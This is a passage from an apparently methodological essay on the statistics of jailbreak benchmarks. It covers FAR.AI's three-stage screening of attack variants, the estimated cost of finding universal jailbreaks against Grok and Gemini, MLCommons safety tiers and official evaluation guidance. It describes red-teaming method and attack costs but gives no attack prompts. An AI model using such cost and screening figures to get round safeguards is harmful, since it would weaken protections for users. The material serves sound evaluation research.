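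Elimination is poorly suited to producing a full ranking, because the models dropped early have imprecise scores. Stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant tends to exaggerate that difference. For claims about jailbreaks in general, each batch has to include new attack families, because otherwise the test could give very precise results for five attacks without providing any information about others.

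### What FAR.AI's staged screen does to its counts

FAR.AI tests in three stages, dropping weak attacks rather than weak models. An attack variant must succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests, then 12 of 24, then 54 of 72. The table shows how often variants with different true success rates in one domain would pass, assuming that requests are independent draws and the judge's verdicts are correct.

| True success rate | Passes the first stage | Counts as universal |
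|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | Under 1% |
| 70% | 94% | 21% |
| 75% | 97% | 55% |
| 80% | 99% | 88% |
| 85% | Over 99% | 99% |

The early stages lose few good variants and save a lot of money. In Timm and colleagues' model of an attacker, screening each variant on 8 requests lowers the typical cost of finding a universal jailbreak from $925 to $164 for Grok and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini. Longer screens save less, and with 30 requests the costs are $323 and $979.

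The problem is the final threshold, where a variant with a true rate of exactly 75% has about an even chance of passing. A variant also has five chances to pass, because passing in any one domain is enough. If its true rate were 70% in all five domains and the results were independent, it would count as universal about two times in three.

FAR.AI's counts of 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini are therefore not counts of variants whose true success rate is at least 75%. Weak variants are much more common than strong ones in a random sample, so luck probably lifts more variants over the threshold than it drops below it. The judge also misses some successes, which lowers the counts, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. The published intervals don't account for the choice of requests, and a slightly harder set of 72 could move many borderline variants below the threshold together.

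FAR.AI's cost model uses a stricter standard. It requires 103 requests to confirm a variant. That gives an 80% chance of accepting a variant whose true success rate is 85%, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one whose true rate is 75%. If the higher rate were 80% instead of 85%, the model would require 441 requests. With 72 requests, holding the chance of false acceptance to 5% would require 61 successes instead of 54.

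None of this casts doubt on the order of Grok and Gemini, which were judged by the same rule and have counts that are far apart. It would matter for two models with closer counts, such as 18 and 25. Publishing the counts at several thresholds would show how much they depend on borderline variants.

### Tiers instead of ranks

Many decisions don't require ranking the models. A company choosing a chatbot may only want to avoid the weak ones, and a regulator may only want to know whether a model meets a minimum standard. Five attack families are usually enough to distinguish models 20 points apart, while a general claim about a 2-point difference requires 210. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small studies can be useful when researchers lack the resources for large ones, but point out that others then have to repeat the work to make fair comparisons.

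MLCommons already publishes tiers based on a model's rate of harmful responses divided by that of a reference model. A ratio up to 0.5 is rated "Very Good", below 1.5 "Good", below 3 "Fair", and 3 or more "Poor". If C were the reference in the invented test, A to E would all be "Good" and F would be "Fair". That grouping is close to what the data can support. Dividing by the reference model's rate also cancels much of the effect of choosing strong or weak attacks.

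Models near a boundary between grades are still hard to grade. E's ratio is 1.39, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.8 for these five attacks, so E could be "Good" or "Fair". F's interval, 1.8 to 2.8, stays within "Fair". A publisher could list both grades for E until it has more data.

The top grade, "Excellent", is harder to justify because it requires a rate of at most 0.1%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes, but the benchmark has at most 2,904 combinations of request and attack per model. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses would also keep a perfectly robust model out of this grade.

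Tiers with fixed boundaries can be more sensitive than ranks to the choice of method. FAR.AI calls a model's safeguards weak if a universal jailbreak costs less than $500 and strong if it costs more than $5,000. Grok is weak in four domains when the attacker screens variants first, but moderate in all four when the attacker tests every variant in full. The same change moves Gemini's cyber grade from moderate to strong, but the order of the two models stays the same. Tiers based on which models the data can separate would avoid this, though a model's tier could then change when the publisher adds other models.

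Two or three tiers, with intervals that reflect the uncertainty, would serve most readers better than 54 numbered places. For them, telling apart models as close as I and J is not worth the extra testing. Finer comparisons are worth it when a specific decision depends on them, such as deciding whether an update has made a model less safe.

### What institutes and benchmark bodies ask for

Official guidance for other kinds of AI tests already includes much of this advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends power analysis where possible, several trials per item, standard errors or intervals, and checking AI judges against human labels. It also says testers should keep full logs and use separate data for tuning a test and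 for producing the final result. It treats preregistration as best practice, including drafting the report before testing the model. But it explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, so it sets no standard for jailbreak rankings.

NIST is working on similar guidance for the United States. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing and running benchmarks and analysing and reporting the results. A companion report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommends mixed models, which a jailbreak tester could use to estimate how much the differences between AI models depend on the attack.

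MLCommons has the most relevant rule because it applies to jailbreaks. After consulting its members, it decided to publish a model's results for a single kind of harm only with margins of error. Maple and colleagues then withheld all such results from the 2026 benchmark because each kind of harm had only 24 original requests and the judge's error rate was above target. The judge also gave yes-or-no verdicts, so any margin of error would have reflected only sampling error.
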